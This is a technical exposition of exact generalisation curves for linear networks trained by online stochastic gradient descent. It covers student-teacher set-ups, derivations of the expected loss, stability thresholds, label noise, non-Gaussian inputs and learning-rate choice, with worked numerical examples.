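# Exact generalisation curves for linear networks trained by online stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions

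## A linear network that learns from one example at a time

A linear network computes its output as a weighted sum of its inputs. Online stochastic gradient descent (online SGD, or one-pass SGD) trains the network on one example at a time, adjusting the weights slightly in proportion to the error and then discarding the example. A fairly short calculation gives the exact average error on unseen data at every step of this training, which is possible for very few learning systems. Engineers have used the method to filter signals since 1960, and machine-learning theorists now use it as a reference case for comparison with larger networks.

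### Student, teacher and update

The usual set-up has two networks. The teacher is a fixed network that generates the labels, and the student is the network in training. Both receive the same N inputs, x = (x₁, …, x_N). A linear teacher with weights w* produces the label

y = w*·x + ε,

where w*·x is the sum of each input times its weight and ε is label noise, a random number with mean zero and variance σ² that does not depend on the inputs. Setting σ² = 0 gives a noiseless teacher. The student predicts w·x, pays the squared loss (w·x − y)², and updates its weights by

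w ← w − η x (w·x − y).

Each step moves the weights against the gradient of half the squared error, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (Valeyre, 2026) and *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) place the factor of two differently, so their step sizes equal η/2.

A small example shows what one update does. There are two inputs, a noiseless teacher with weights (1, 2), a student that starts at (0, 0), and η = 0.1. The first example is x = (1, −1). Its label is 1 − 2 = −1 and the student predicts 0, so the error is 1 and the update moves the student's weights to (−0.1, 0.1). The student would now predict −0.2 on the same example, which reduces the error to 0.8. But the first weight has moved from 0 to −0.1, further from the teacher's value of 1.

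Whether this step helped on new data depends on how the inputs vary. Assume that they have mean zero. Their covariance matrix Σ then has the average of xᵢxⱼ in row i and column j. Its eigenvectors u₁, …, u_N are perpendicular directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue λ_k is the variance of the inputs along u_k. The list of eigenvalues is the input spectrum. Write d_k = u_k·(w − w*) for the student's weight error along the k-th direction. The average squared error on a new example is then

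L(w) = λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + … + λ_N d_N² + σ².

No student can remove the last term, and subtracting it from the loss gives the excess loss. A weight error of a given size adds more to the excess loss along a direction in which the inputs vary more. If the student's weights start at zero, d_k² initially equals the task power v_k² = (u_k·w*)², the squared component of the teacher's weights along u_k. The spectrum and the task powers therefore determine the starting excess loss.

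Suppose the two inputs above are uncorrelated with variances 4 and 1. The task powers are 1 and 4, and the excess loss starts at 4·1 + 1·4 = 8. (A teacher with weights (2, 1) has the same length but would give a starting excess loss of 17.) After the update the excess loss is 4·1.21 + 1·3.61 = 8.45, so the step reduced the error on its own example but raised the error on new ones. The average update over all possible first examples is −ηΣ(w − w*) = (0.4, 0.2), which moves both weights toward the teacher's. Widrow and Lehr call the single-example gradient an unbiased estimate of the true one. The scatter around the average is gradient noise, and any exact formula for the loss has to account for it.

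### Why fresh examples measure the test error

The weights just before step t depend only on earlier examples. If every example is drawn independently, the next one is independent of those weights, and Valeyre's whole derivation relies on this independence. With the weights held fixed, the average of (w·x − y)² over the possible next examples is therefore exactly L(w). The error on the next example, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the test error, so a training log of these errors can serve as a test curve without held-out data.

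An error logged after the update is biased, because the update multiplies the error on its own example by 1 − η|x|², where |x|² is the sum of the squared inputs (0.8 in the case above). For the usual small learning rates, the logged error is too low. A single squared error is also a poor estimate, since with Gaussian inputs and noise its standard deviation is √2 times its mean. Averaging about 200 consecutive errors reduces the uncertainty to 10 per cent, provided the weights barely change over those examples.

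When a network trains on a fixed set of examples, its training error and test error can diverge. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, trained a linear student repeatedly on the same noisy examples. Its training error fell steadily, while its test error fell and then rose. When every example is new, there is no separate training error to diverge from the test error. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) makes the same point in statistical terms: one-pass descent directly optimises the population risk, which is the loss over the whole distribution, while ordinary training optimises the loss over a sample.

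"Generalisation" therefore means something narrower here than in most writing on neural networks. It covers how fast the loss falls per example and the level at which it stops falling. Valeyre finds that a student with a constant, sufficiently small η recovers a noiseless teacher exactly, but that noisy labels leave an excess loss, which is proportional to both η and σ² when η is small.

The only randomness left in L(w) comes from the weights, which depend on which examples arrived. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Features*, remove it by averaging L(w) over all possible training sequences. The result is the expected loss, a deterministic function of the step number, learning rate, spectrum, task powers and noise.

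### An exact average and an upper bound

Much of the theory of SGD gives upper bounds on the loss rather than exact averages. An upper bound guarantees that the loss after t examples is at most a stated amount for every input distribution in some class, whereas an exact average gives the mean loss for one specified distribution. Bounds are useful when little is known about the data. They are less useful for choosing between two learning rates, because the rate with the lower bound may not have the lower loss. Exact averages can rank the two rates, and a simulation can refute them. Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, tested their formula by simulating a network with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, and the mean of 100 runs followed it.

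A common rule for the learning rate depends only on the steepest curvature of the loss, which is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. For 100 uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, it allows any η below 2. This is correct for gradient descent on the average loss. For online SGD on Gaussian inputs, the limit is 2/(N + 2), or about 0.02, which is about a hundred times smaller. Werfel and colleagues derived this limit exactly, and Valeyre extends their result to any covariance.

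Advani and colleagues found that standard generalisation bounds based on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels, predicted the test error of deep networks inaccurately. They derived another bound that takes gradient descent into account, and it matched their simulations qualitatively.

The expected loss can also mislead, because it can diverge even when almost every run converges. With a single standard Gaussian input and a noiseless teacher, each example multiplies the student's squared weight error by (1 − ηx²)², a factor whose average is 1 − 2η + 3η². Once η exceeds 2/3, this average is above 1 and the expected loss diverges. Yet for η just above 2/3, almost every run still converges because the average *logarithm* of the factor is negative. The mean diverges because of rare runs with very large inputs. This discrepancy becomes small with many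 inputs of similar variance, which is one reason to work in high dimensions, but plotting the spread of a few runs next to the predicted mean is still worthwhile.

### What a linear model can stand for

A single linear layer is linear regression, which is poorly suited to recognising photographs. It is still worth solving, partly because the prediction is linear in the weights, so the averages that determine the expected loss obey a closed set of equations without approximation. The solution is also useful more widely because it requires linearity only in the *weights*. If the inputs x are replaced by any fixed list of nonlinear features ψ(x), the student w·ψ(x) follows the same update, with the covariance of the features in place of Σ.

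A very wide neural network comes close to this form if training changes each weight only slightly (lazy training). Its output is then nearly a linear function of the weight changes, and the features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at the start of training. Bordelon and Pehlevan used this approximation to predict the test loss of wide networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The target can also be nonlinear. They split any target of finite variance into a part that some weights w* reproduce and a remainder uncorrelated with every feature. The remainder adds a constant to the loss, much as label noise does.

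It is less clear how far this carries over to the networks people use in practice. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count linearised networks among the field's solvable cases, alongside deep linear networks, which are linear in the data but not in the weights. They also point out that linearised networks cannot learn new features and often lead to overestimates of how many examples a real network needs.

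### From Adaline to learning curves

The update rule is older than most of the theory around it. In *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, Widrow and Hoff (1960) described Adaline, a machine with a 4×4 array of toggle switches. An operator set a pattern, read the error off a meter, and adjusted 17 gains by hand so that each removed one seventeenth of the error. Since every input was +1 or −1, this is online SGD with η = 1/17. Widrow and Hoff already distinguished training on fresh patterns from training on a fixed set repeated over and over. In one experiment, the best setting for 100 noisy patterns misclassified 12 of them, while settings fitted to ten of the patterns misclassified between 19 and 28. The rule became the least-mean-squares (LMS) filter, and Widrow and Lehr record its commercial use in high-speed modems and in echo cancellers for long-distance telephone lines. By the mid-1980s, signal-processing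 engineers had worked out when its mean-square error converges for Gaussian inputs.

Physicists came to the problem separately in the 1990s. They wanted to study networks with hidden units, for which no exact formula at finite N was available, and they found that when the number of inputs is very large, a few overlaps between student and teacher weights (order parameters) determine the loss. Saad and Solla's *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* gave a solution for two-layer networks that becomes exact as the number of inputs grows. Interest revived around 2019, when *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) proved that the physicists' equations hold in that limit, with an error that shrinks as 1/√N. Bordelon and Pehlevan then extended the finite-N calculation of Werfel and colleagues to inputs with any covariance,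 and *High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares* (Collins–Woodfin and Paquette, 2023) described the limit in which the number of samples grows in proportion to N. Valeyre remarks that researchers in these separate traditions do not always know each other's results, and his own stability condition coincides with the one for the LMS filter.

### The choices behind a formula

Two formulas for "the" learning curve of online SGD can disagree because their authors chose different settings.

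| Work | Inputs | Noise | Limit | Trained layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werfel and colleagues | Gaussian, uncorrelated, equal variance | none | none, any N | one |
| Bordelon and Pehlevan | Gaussian or arbitrary features, any covariance | none at first, then an unlearnable part of the target | none, any N | one |
| Valeyre | Gaussian, any covariance | Gaussian label noise | none, any N | one |
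| Goldt and colleagues | Gaussian, uncorrelated, equal variance | Gaussian label noise | N → ∞, fixed number of hidden units | first only, or both |

The curve depends on more than the covariance Σ of the inputs, because the size of the gradient noise depends on their fourth moments, which are averages of products of four inputs. Σ determines these moments for Gaussian inputs, but not in general. By Valeyre's formulas, the largest stable η for ten uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 is 2/12 if the inputs are Gaussian and 2/10 if they are ±1. Whether the curve can reach zero excess loss at a constant learning rate depends on label noise.

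The choice of limit needs the most care, since several limits have similar names. One can keep N finite, send N to infinity while shrinking η at a rate that preserves gradient noise, or shrink η faster, so that the noise vanishes and the student follows the average gradient. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) uses the last limit. *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* (Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) connects these regimes with another, in which the hidden layer becomes very wide.

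Finally, the analysis depends on the number of trained layers. If the student has one, its expected loss follows from a linear recursion. If it has two or more, its effective weights are products of the trained weights, so its learning dynamics are nonlinear even though its output is still a weighted sum of the inputs.

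## Deriving the expected loss step by step

Each step of the derivation squares the weight error after an update and averages over the example used in that update. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each update multiplies the expected loss by a single number. Correlated inputs require a matrix instead. Both results are exact for Gaussian inputs, as long as every update uses a new, independent example.

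### Uncorrelated inputs

Werfel and colleagues take N independent Gaussian inputs with mean zero and variance 1, and a noiseless teacher. Write d = w − w* for the weight error. The student's error on an example x is w·x − w*·x = d·x, so subtracting w* from both sides of the update gives

d ← d − η x (d·x).

The teacher now matters only through the starting value of d. All the variances are 1, so the excess loss is the squared length |d|² = d₁² + … + d_N².

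Consider a single weight j, and let s_j be the sum of d_k x_k over all the *other* weights. After the update, the error of weight j is

d_j′ = d_j (1 − η x_j²) − η x_j s_j.

The first term depends on the weight's own error. The second arises because the update uses only the total error d·x, so weight j also moves in response to errors in the other weights.

Now square this and average over the new example, writing ⟨…⟩ for the average. The example is independent of the current weights, so d stays fixed during the averaging. Three terms result:

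- The square of the first term gives d_j² ⟨(1 − ηx_j²)²⟩ = d_j² (1 − 2η + 3η²). The 3 is the Gaussian fourth moment, ⟨x_j⁴⟩ = 3.
- The cross term averages to zero, because every part of it contains one factor x_k that is independent of x_j and has mean zero.
- The square of the second term gives η² times the sum of d_k² over the other weights.

Summing over all N weights, each d_k² appears once with its own factor and N − 1 times as a disturbance to some other weight. The average of |d|² after the update is therefore

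(1 − 2η + 3η² + (N − 1)η²) |d|² = (1 − 2η + (N + 2)η²) |d|².

The factor is the same for every d, so each new example multiplies the expected loss by it again:

L_t = (1 − 2η + (N + 2)η²)^t L₀.

The average gradient on its own would multiply every weight error by 1 − η, and so the loss by (1 − η)² = 1 − 2η + η². Gradient noise contributes the rest of the loss factor, with 2η² coming from the variation of x_j² around its mean and (N − 1)η² from the other weights. Werfel and colleagues instead count the 2η² as part of the "gradient signal" and use "gradient noise" only for the (N − 1)η² term. The difference is negligible when there are many inputs.

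For N = 100 and η = 0.01, the average gradient contributes 0.9801 to the factor that multiplies the expected loss at each step. The variation of x_j² adds 0.0002 and the other 99 weights add 0.0099, for a total of 0.9902. After 500 steps the expected loss is 0.9902⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, of its initial value. The average gradient alone would reach that level in about 245 steps, so the noise roughly doubles the training time.

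Werfel and colleagues derived the formula for a network with M outputs, but M does not appear in it because each output has its own weights and error, and the same calculation applies to each separately. M does affect the result for node perturbation, a training rule that adds random noise to the outputs and moves the weights according to whether the noise raised or lowered the error. Its average update is the same as that of stochastic gradient descent, but the factor becomes 1 − 2η + (M + 2)(N + 2)η², and the added noise contributes a separate constant term. For 20 inputs and 25 outputs, the coefficient of η² is 594 for node perturbation and 22 for stochastic gradient descent.

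### Correlated inputs and batches

For correlated inputs the length of d is not enough, because the same error costs more in some directions than in others. Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore follow the error matrix

C_t = ⟨d dᵀ⟩.

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix C_t is the product of the errors of weights i and j, averaged over all training sequences of t steps. The expected excess loss is L_t = Tr(ΣC_t), where Σ is the input covariance and Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries.

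Suppose each update averages the gradient over a batch of m fresh examples. Let S be the average of x xᵀ over the batch, which is the batch's own estimate of Σ. The update is then d ← (I − ηS)d, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the new error by its own transpose and averaging gives

C_{t+1} = C_t − ηΣC_t − ηC_tΣ + η²⟨S C_t S⟩.

The two terms linear in η depend on S only through its mean, ⟨S⟩ = Σ. The last term contains products of four inputs, averaged over the m² ordered pairs of examples in the batch. In m(m − 1) of these pairs, the two examples are different and independent, and each pair contributes ΣC_tΣ. The remaining m pairs match an example with itself, and each contributes ⟨x xᵀ C_t x xᵀ⟩.

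For Gaussian inputs, a standard result (known as Isserlis's or Wick's theorem) reduces the average of four inputs to covariances, by adding up the three ways of pairing them:

⟨x_i x_j x_k x_l⟩ = Σ_ij Σ_kl + Σ_ik Σ_jl + Σ_il Σ_jk.

If all four are the same input with variance 1, this gives the 3 found above. Multiplying by the (j, k) entry of C_t and summing over j and k turns each of the first two pairings into ΣC_tΣ and the third into Σ Tr(ΣC_t). Collecting the terms gives

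C_{t+1} = (I − ηΣ) C_t (I − ηΣ) + (η²/m) [ΣC_tΣ + Σ Tr(ΣC_t)].

The first term is the effect of the average gradient. The second is η² times the covariance of the batch gradient, and it falls as 1/m. It also shrinks as C_t shrinks, so the noise fades as the student approaches a noiseless teacher. Bordelon and Pehlevan contrast this with an earlier quadratic model in which gradient noise has a constant size. That model settles at a non-zero error even when the teacher is noiseless.

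*A Simplified Analysis of SGD for Linear Regression with Weight Averaging* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) derives the same recursion for m = 1. It defines the loss with a factor of ½, so its losses are half those given here, but its learning rate follows the same convention.

### Why N numbers are enough

C_t has N² entries, which is 16 million for 4,000 features, but the expected loss depends on only N of them when C_t is written in the basis of eigenvectors u_k of Σ. These are the diagonal entries c_k = ⟨d_k²⟩, the mean squared errors along the eigenvectors, and the expected loss is the sum of λ_k c_k.

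The off-diagonal entries ⟨d_k d_l⟩ start at v_k v_l, and each step multiplies them by 1 − η(λ_k + λ_l) + η²(1 + 1/m)λ_kλ_l. They don't affect the loss, which contains only diagonal entries because Σ is diagonal in this basis. They don't affect the diagonal entries through the recursion either, because multiplying by Σ on both sides only rescales each entry, and the trace uses only the diagonal. The off-diagonal entries do matter if the test data have a different covariance from the training data.

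The diagonal entries therefore form a closed system:

c_k′ = [(1 − ηλ_k)² + η²λ_k²/m] c_k + (η²/m) λ_k L_t.

To write this for all directions at once, put the eigenvalues in a column λ, the task powers in a column v² and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of a matrix Λ. Let λλᵀ be the matrix with entries λ_jλ_k. If the student's weights start at zero, c₀ = v², and

L_t = λᵀ Aᵗ v², with A = (I − ηΛ)² + (η²/m)(Λ² + λλᵀ).

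This is Bordelon and Pehlevan's formula for the learning curve. Valeyre obtains the same system without matrices for C_t by working in the eigenvector basis from the start. Uncorrelated Gaussian inputs are independent, so he needs only the averages ⟨x_k²x_j²⟩.

Setting every eigenvalue to 1 recovers the earlier result. The column λ is then an eigenvector of A, with eigenvalue (1 − η)² + (N + 1)η²/m, which is 1 − 2η + (N + 2)η² when m = 1. The loss decays at this rate whatever the teacher's task powers. With unequal eigenvalues, two teachers of the same length can have learning curves of different shapes.

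The form with L_t is also easier to compute, because it takes a few multiplications per direction at each step and does not require storing A.

### How one direction disturbs another

In the equation for c_k, the other directions appear only through L_t. An update moves the weights along u_k by η times the input in that direction times the student's total error, so an error in any direction also moves the weights along u_k. These moves have no preferred sign, but they add to the squared error. Each direction would evolve on its own under the average gradient, but the term λλᵀ couples them.

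For example, if λ = (1, 0.1), v² = (1, 1), η = 0.3 and m = 1, the initial loss is L₀ = 1·1 + 0.1·1 = 1.1. For the first direction, (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 and the noise adds 0.09·(1·1 + 1·1.1) = 0.189, giving c₁ = 0.679. For the second, (1 − 0.03)² = 0.9409 and the noise adds 0.09·(0.01·1 + 0.1·1.1) = 0.0108, giving c₂ = 0.9517. The new expected loss is 0.679 + 0.09517 = 0.774, whereas the exact population gradient, which has no noise, would give 0.49 + 0.09409 = 0.584.

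The table continues this example. Its middle column keeps only the diagonal of λλᵀ, so each direction receives noise only from its own error.

| Step | Exact expected loss | Without coupling | Average gradient only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 1 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.584 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 0.074 | 0.055 |
| 50 | 0.0073 | 0.0052 | 0.0048 |

The coupling hardly affects the expected loss after one step, but by step 50 it raises the loss by about 40 per cent, because noise from the first direction adds error to the second, where learning is slow. Bordelon and Pehlevan made the same comparison for power-law spectra and found that a formula without coupling predicts the wrong optimal batch size.

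The coupling is easiest to see when the teacher has zero weight in the second direction, v² = (1, 0). The student's weight there starts at the correct value, and the average gradient would never change it. But under online SGD, c₂ rises from 0 to 0.009 after one example and peaks at 0.020 after six. By step 20, the first direction has nearly converged, and the second accounts for about 60 per cent of the remaining loss.

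Meterez and colleagues derive upper bounds on the loss by replacing A with a matrix that has the same diagonal and twice the coupling, which is easier to analyse. Since all the entries are non-negative, the larger matrix can only overestimate the loss. In the example above, the bound is 0.784 after one step and 0.0098 after 50, while the exact values are 0.774 and 0.0073.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

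The Gaussian assumption entered at one point only, the average of four inputs. Without it, Bordelon and Pehlevan still obtain an exact recursion, but it needs every fourth moment κ_ijkl = ⟨x_i x_j x_k x_l⟩, with the inputs measured along the eigenvectors of Σ:

C_ij′ = [1 − η(λ_i + λ_j) + η²(1 − 1/m)λ_iλ_j] C_ij + (η²/m) × (the sum of κ_ijkl C_kl over all k and l).

This is much harder to use. A hundred inputs have about 4.4 million distinct fourth moments. The off-diagonal errors also no longer drop out, because κ_iikl can be non-zero when k and l differ. The spectrum and the task powers are then no longer enough to determine the learning curve.

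For example, let z be a standard Gaussian variable and give the student two features, z and (z³ − 3z)/√6. Both have variance 1 and they are uncorrelated, although the first determines the second. Teachers with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same task powers, so the Gaussian formula gives them the same curve. At η = 0.01, it predicts that the first training example lowers the expected loss by 0.039, from 2 to 1.961. The true reductions are 0.024 for the teacher with weights (1, 1) and 0.034 for the teacher with weights (1, −1).

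The correction is simple when the inputs are independent and have equal variance. Valeyre expresses it through the kurtosis κ, which is the average fourth power of an input divided by its squared variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian input and 1 for an input that is always +1 or −1. The fourth moment entered the isotropic derivation only through the term 3η², which becomes κη², so N + 2 becomes N + κ − 1. The kurtosis hardly matters with N = 100 inputs. At η = 0.01, the loss left after 500 examples is 0.66 per cent for ±1 inputs, 0.73 per cent for Gaussian inputs and 0.85 per cent for Laplace inputs, which have heavier tails and a kurtosis of 6.

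Dependence between the inputs can matter much more. Suppose half the examples are blank, with every input zero, and the other half are Gaussian with every input multiplied by √2. The inputs are still uncorrelated with variance 1, and each has a kurtosis of 6, just like the Laplace inputs. But they are large or small together, so ⟨x_j²x_k²⟩ is 2 instead of 1 for j ≠ k, and the coefficient of η² is 2(N + 2) = 204 instead of 105. At η = 0.01 the factor is 1.0004, so the expected loss grows, whereas it would shrink for independent inputs. Images whose overall contrast varies have some of this dependence, which checking the kurtosis of each feature separately would miss.

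When the fourth moments are unknown, a bound may be enough. Bordelon and Pehlevan assume that for some number α and every positive-semidefinite matrix G (a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues),

⟨x xᵀ G x xᵀ⟩ ≤ (α + 1) ΣGΣ + α Σ Tr(ΣG),

where ≤ means that the right side minus the left is positive-semidefinite. The expected loss is then at most the Gaussian formula with the batch size m replaced by m/α. Gaussian inputs satisfy the condition with α = 1, and the bound is then exact. If α = 2, the student does at least as well as one that trains on Gaussian inputs with half the batch size.

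The bound can be loose. The smallest valid α is 2.5 for both the Laplace inputs and the half-blank inputs, so with N = 100, η = 0.01 and m = 1, the bound on the factor is 1.0054 in both cases. The true factor is 1.0004 for the half-blank inputs, which is close to the bound, but 0.9905 for the Laplace inputs. The loss therefore falls steadily for the Laplace inputs, although a bound above 1 does not guarantee convergence.

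How far real features depart from the Gaussian case has to be measured. For random nonlinear features of MNIST and CIFAR images, Bordelon and Pehlevan compared a matrix of summed fourth moments with its Gaussian prediction and found differences of about 5 per cent. This is encouraging, but each entry sums many moments, so deviations of opposite sign can cancel.

### Checking a derivation by simulation

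The formula should first pass three checks on paper. As m grows, it must approach the average-gradient result. With a single input of variance 1, it must reduce to 1 − 2η + 3η². Finally, a change of units must not affect the predicted loss. If every input becomes ten times larger, the eigenvalues rise by a factor of 100, and dividing η and the task powers by 100 must cancel this. This last check catches missing factors of η, such as those dropped in one intermediate line of Bordelon and Pehlevan's appendix and restored two equations later.

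A simulation can then test a single step. It fixes the weight error, draws many independent examples, applies one update for each from the same starting point, and averages the resulting losses. It needs no test examples because the teacher is known and the loss of each updated student is the sum of λ_k d_k². In the two-direction example, the loss after one update has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the mean of 100,000 draws is accurate to about 0.002. That is enough to distinguish the correct value, 0.774, from the 0.764 that results from omitting the coupling. If the one-step average is right for every starting error, the whole curve is right, because the recursion only repeats that step.

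Comparing the formula with full training runs checks both the algebra and the code. Werfel and colleagues trained networks with 20 inputs at the learning rate that converges fastest, where their formula predicts that the loss is multiplied by 21/22 at each example. They plotted the mean and standard deviation of the loss over 100 runs. Valeyre used ten inputs of unequal variance, added label noise, and averaged 40,000 runs at each of four step sizes, one of them too large for convergence.

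The number of runs needed to check the formula depends on how much the loss varies between runs. For 100 uncorrelated Gaussian inputs and η = 0.01, the loss of a single run after 500 examples has a standard deviation of about 32 per cent of its mean. A single run that ends 30 per cent above the formula is therefore no evidence against it, but the mean of 100 runs should agree to within a few per cent. The spread is much larger with few inputs and a large learning rate. For a single input and η = 0.5, reducing the standard error to 10 per cent of the mean after five examples takes about 200,000 runs.

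In *On the learning mechanism of adaptive filters* (2000), Nascimento and Sayed found that at large step sizes, averaged simulation curves tend to fall faster than the mean-square theory predicts, and can converge even where the theory predicts divergence. The theory is still correct in such cases, but a modest sample usually misses the rare runs that dominate the true mean. They warn that a reliable average can take tens of thousands of runs or more. If a simulated mean lies below the formula, it is worth checking whether the gap closes with more runs or a smaller η before looking for a mistake in the algebra.

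Using the squared error on each new example in place of the known loss adds further scatter. Maruo and Bermudez (2023), in *On the variance of the Least Mean Square squared-error sample curve*, studied this scatter for a filter that had already converged, with noisy labels. With Gaussian noise, 95 per cent of the individual squared errors lie between about 0.001 and 5 times their mean. They point out that a filter's operator has only one run, so the spread matters as well as the mean.

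The expected loss is the average of the loss over runs, not the loss of the average weights. Because the gradient noise has mean zero, the average weight error along u_k is multiplied by exactly 1 − ηλ_k at each step, as it would be under the average gradient. Someone who averages the students' weights before computing the loss will therefore get 0.584 instead of 0.774 in the two-direction example, and may wrongly conclude that gradient noise has no effect.

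## Setting the learning rate and batch size

With uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and a noiseless teacher, each new example multiplies the expected loss by r = 1 − 2η + (N + 2)η². Training converges if r < 1, and it converges fastest at the learning rate η that minimises r. Label noise, correlated inputs and batches each change this analysis.

### The fastest stable rate

The expected loss falls only if r is below 1, which requires (N + 2)η² < 2η, or

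η < 2/(N + 2).

r is quadratic in η and reaches its minimum, 1 − 1/(N + 2), at η = 1/(N + 2), which is half this limit. For N = 100, the limit is 0.0196 and the learning rate that minimises r is 0.0098. At that learning rate, the expected loss falls to 1 per cent of its starting value in 467 examples.

At η = 0.02, just above the limit, the factor is 1 − 0.04 + 102 × 0.0004 = 1.0008. The expected loss now grows, but it takes about 1,000 examples to reach 2.2 times its starting value, so in a short run the student appears to have stopped learning.

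The parabola is symmetric, so learning rates 50 per cent above and 50 per cent below the optimum both give three quarters of the best speed. The lower rate is better because it is further from the limit and, when the labels are noisy, leaves a smaller final error.

### Label noise and the final error

With label noise of variance σ², the student's error on an example becomes d·x − ε, and the update gains a term ηεx. The noise has mean zero and is independent of everything else, so it adds only its own square, η²σ²⟨|x|²⟩ = η²σ²N. The expected excess loss then follows

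L_{t+1} = r L_t + η²σ²N.

It stops changing when the added noise balances the contraction. Setting L_{t+1} = L_t gives

L_∞ = σ²ηN / (2 − η(N + 2)).

For N = 100, the excess loss settles at 1.02σ² with η = 0.01 and at 0.053σ² with η = 0.001. The smaller rate makes the final excess loss about 19 times lower but needs about five times as many examples to get close to it. At the learning rate that converges fastest, the excess loss is σ²N/(N + 2), so the student's total squared error is almost twice the minimum that label noise allows.

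A student's error can also be lower at the start of training than at the end. If the teacher's signal is weak and the excess loss starts at 0.5σ², training at η = 0.01 raises it to 1.02σ². Bordelon and Pehlevan point out that for correlated inputs, the curve can have a local maximum when the noise is large enough.

Changing the rate during training avoids most of this trade-off. The value of η that minimises the next expected loss is

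η_t = L_t / ((N + 2)L_t + Nσ²).

For any fixed η, a lower loss now means a lower loss after the next step, so choosing the best rate at each step also gives the best result at the end. The best rate starts near 1/(N + 2), while the excess loss is far above the noise, then falls and is close to 1/t late in training. The table gives the expected excess loss, in units of σ², for N = 100 and a starting value of 10.

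| Examples | η = 0.01 | η = 0.001 | Best rate at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.09 | 3.90 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 1.54 | 0.17 |
| 2,000 | 1.02 | 0.28 | 0.067 |
| 5,000 | 1.02 | 0.053 | 0.023 |

A least-squares fit to all 5,000 examples would leave an excess error of 0.020σ², so a well-chosen schedule loses little by discarding each example after use. In practice L_t and σ² are unknown, so people approximate the schedule by holding the learning rate constant and then lowering it.

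The 1/t decay is risky when the inputs have unequal variances. Under η_t = 1/t, the average gradient shrinks the squared error along a direction of variance λ roughly as t^(−2λ). If λ is 0.01, about three quarters of the squared error remains after a million examples. An alternative is to keep the rate constant and average the student's weights over many steps. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* that the noise contribution then falls as 1/t instead of settling at a floor.

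The formula for L_∞ also helps to diagnose a loss that has stopped falling. With N = 100, halving η from 0.01 to 0.005 should lower the total loss from 2.02σ² to 1.34σ². If the loss hardly changes, gradient noise is not keeping it high. The remaining possible causes are label noise, a part of the target that the student cannot represent, or a direction that it has barely begun to learn. More training lowers the loss only in the last case.

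### Correlated inputs and the effective rank

For inputs with unequal eigenvalues λ_k, the stability limit depends on the whole spectrum. Valeyre, in his paper of November 2026, proves that online SGD on Gaussian inputs converges in mean square exactly when η is below the value that solves

h(η) = ½ × (the sum over k of ηλ_k / (1 − ηλ_k)) = 1.

The solution always lies below 1/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. Valeyre's step size is half of η, so the thresholds given here are twice his. Setting all N eigenvalues to 1 gives Nη = 2(1 − η), so η = 2/(N + 2), the isotropic limit.

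The proof uses the matrix A that advances the mean squared errors along the eigenvectors by one step. For m = 1, A is a diagonal matrix plus the rank-one matrix η²λλᵀ. A is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so the errors converge if and only if I − A is positive definite.

Without the rank-one part, I − A would be diagonal with entries 2ηλ_k(1 − ηλ_k), which are all positive if η < 1/λ₁. Dividing each row and each column by the square root of the corresponding entry turns I − A into the identity minus another rank-one matrix, without changing whether it is positive definite. All but one of the eigenvalues of the rescaled matrix are 1. The last is 1 minus the sum over k of η²λ_k² / (2ηλ_k(1 − ηλ_k)), which simplifies to 1 − h(η) and is positive exactly when h(η) < 1.

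Above the threshold, any initial error grows, because all entries of A are positive and so its leading eigenvector has only positive components. The only exception is a student that starts at the teacher's weights and trains without noise.

Solving for the threshold takes a few lines of code, but simple bounds are often enough. Write Tr Σ for the sum of the eigenvalues. The critical rate η_c satisfies

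2/(Tr Σ + 2λ₁) ≤ η_c < 2/Tr Σ.

The effective rank R is the trace divided by λ₁. It equals N when all variances are equal and is smaller otherwise. The product η_cλ₁ lies between 2/(R + 2) and 2/R, so for a given R the number of inputs can change it only within these narrow bounds.

With 100 inputs, ten of variance 1 and ninety of variance 0.01, the effective rank is 10.9 and the critical learning rate is 0.157, eight times the 0.0196 for 100 inputs of variance 1. The ninety low-variance inputs hardly affect stability, but their weights are learned slowly. Valeyre's bound on the relaxation time implies that, at any constant learning rate, the loss eventually takes more than Tr Σ/(4λ_N), or about 270, examples to fall by a factor of e. With 100 inputs of equal variance, it takes about 100 examples at the learning rate that reduces the loss fastest.

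For power-law spectra, Valeyre finds a critical step size of 0.306 (η = 0.61) when the eigenvalues are 1/k², for every N from 100 upward, and 0.125 (η = 0.25) when they are 1/k and N = 1,000. The table adds other cases calculated from the same equation.

| Eigenvalues | Effective rank, N = 1,000 | Critical η, N = 100 | Critical η, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all equal to 1 | 1,000 | 0.0196 | 0.0020 |
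| 1/√k | 61.8 | 0.104 | 0.032 |
| 1/k | 7.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 1/k² | 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The critical rate falls in proportion to 1/N only for the flat spectrum. When the eigenvalues decay faster than 1/k, their sum converges and the critical rate approaches a constant, so adding more weak features does not require a smaller learning rate.

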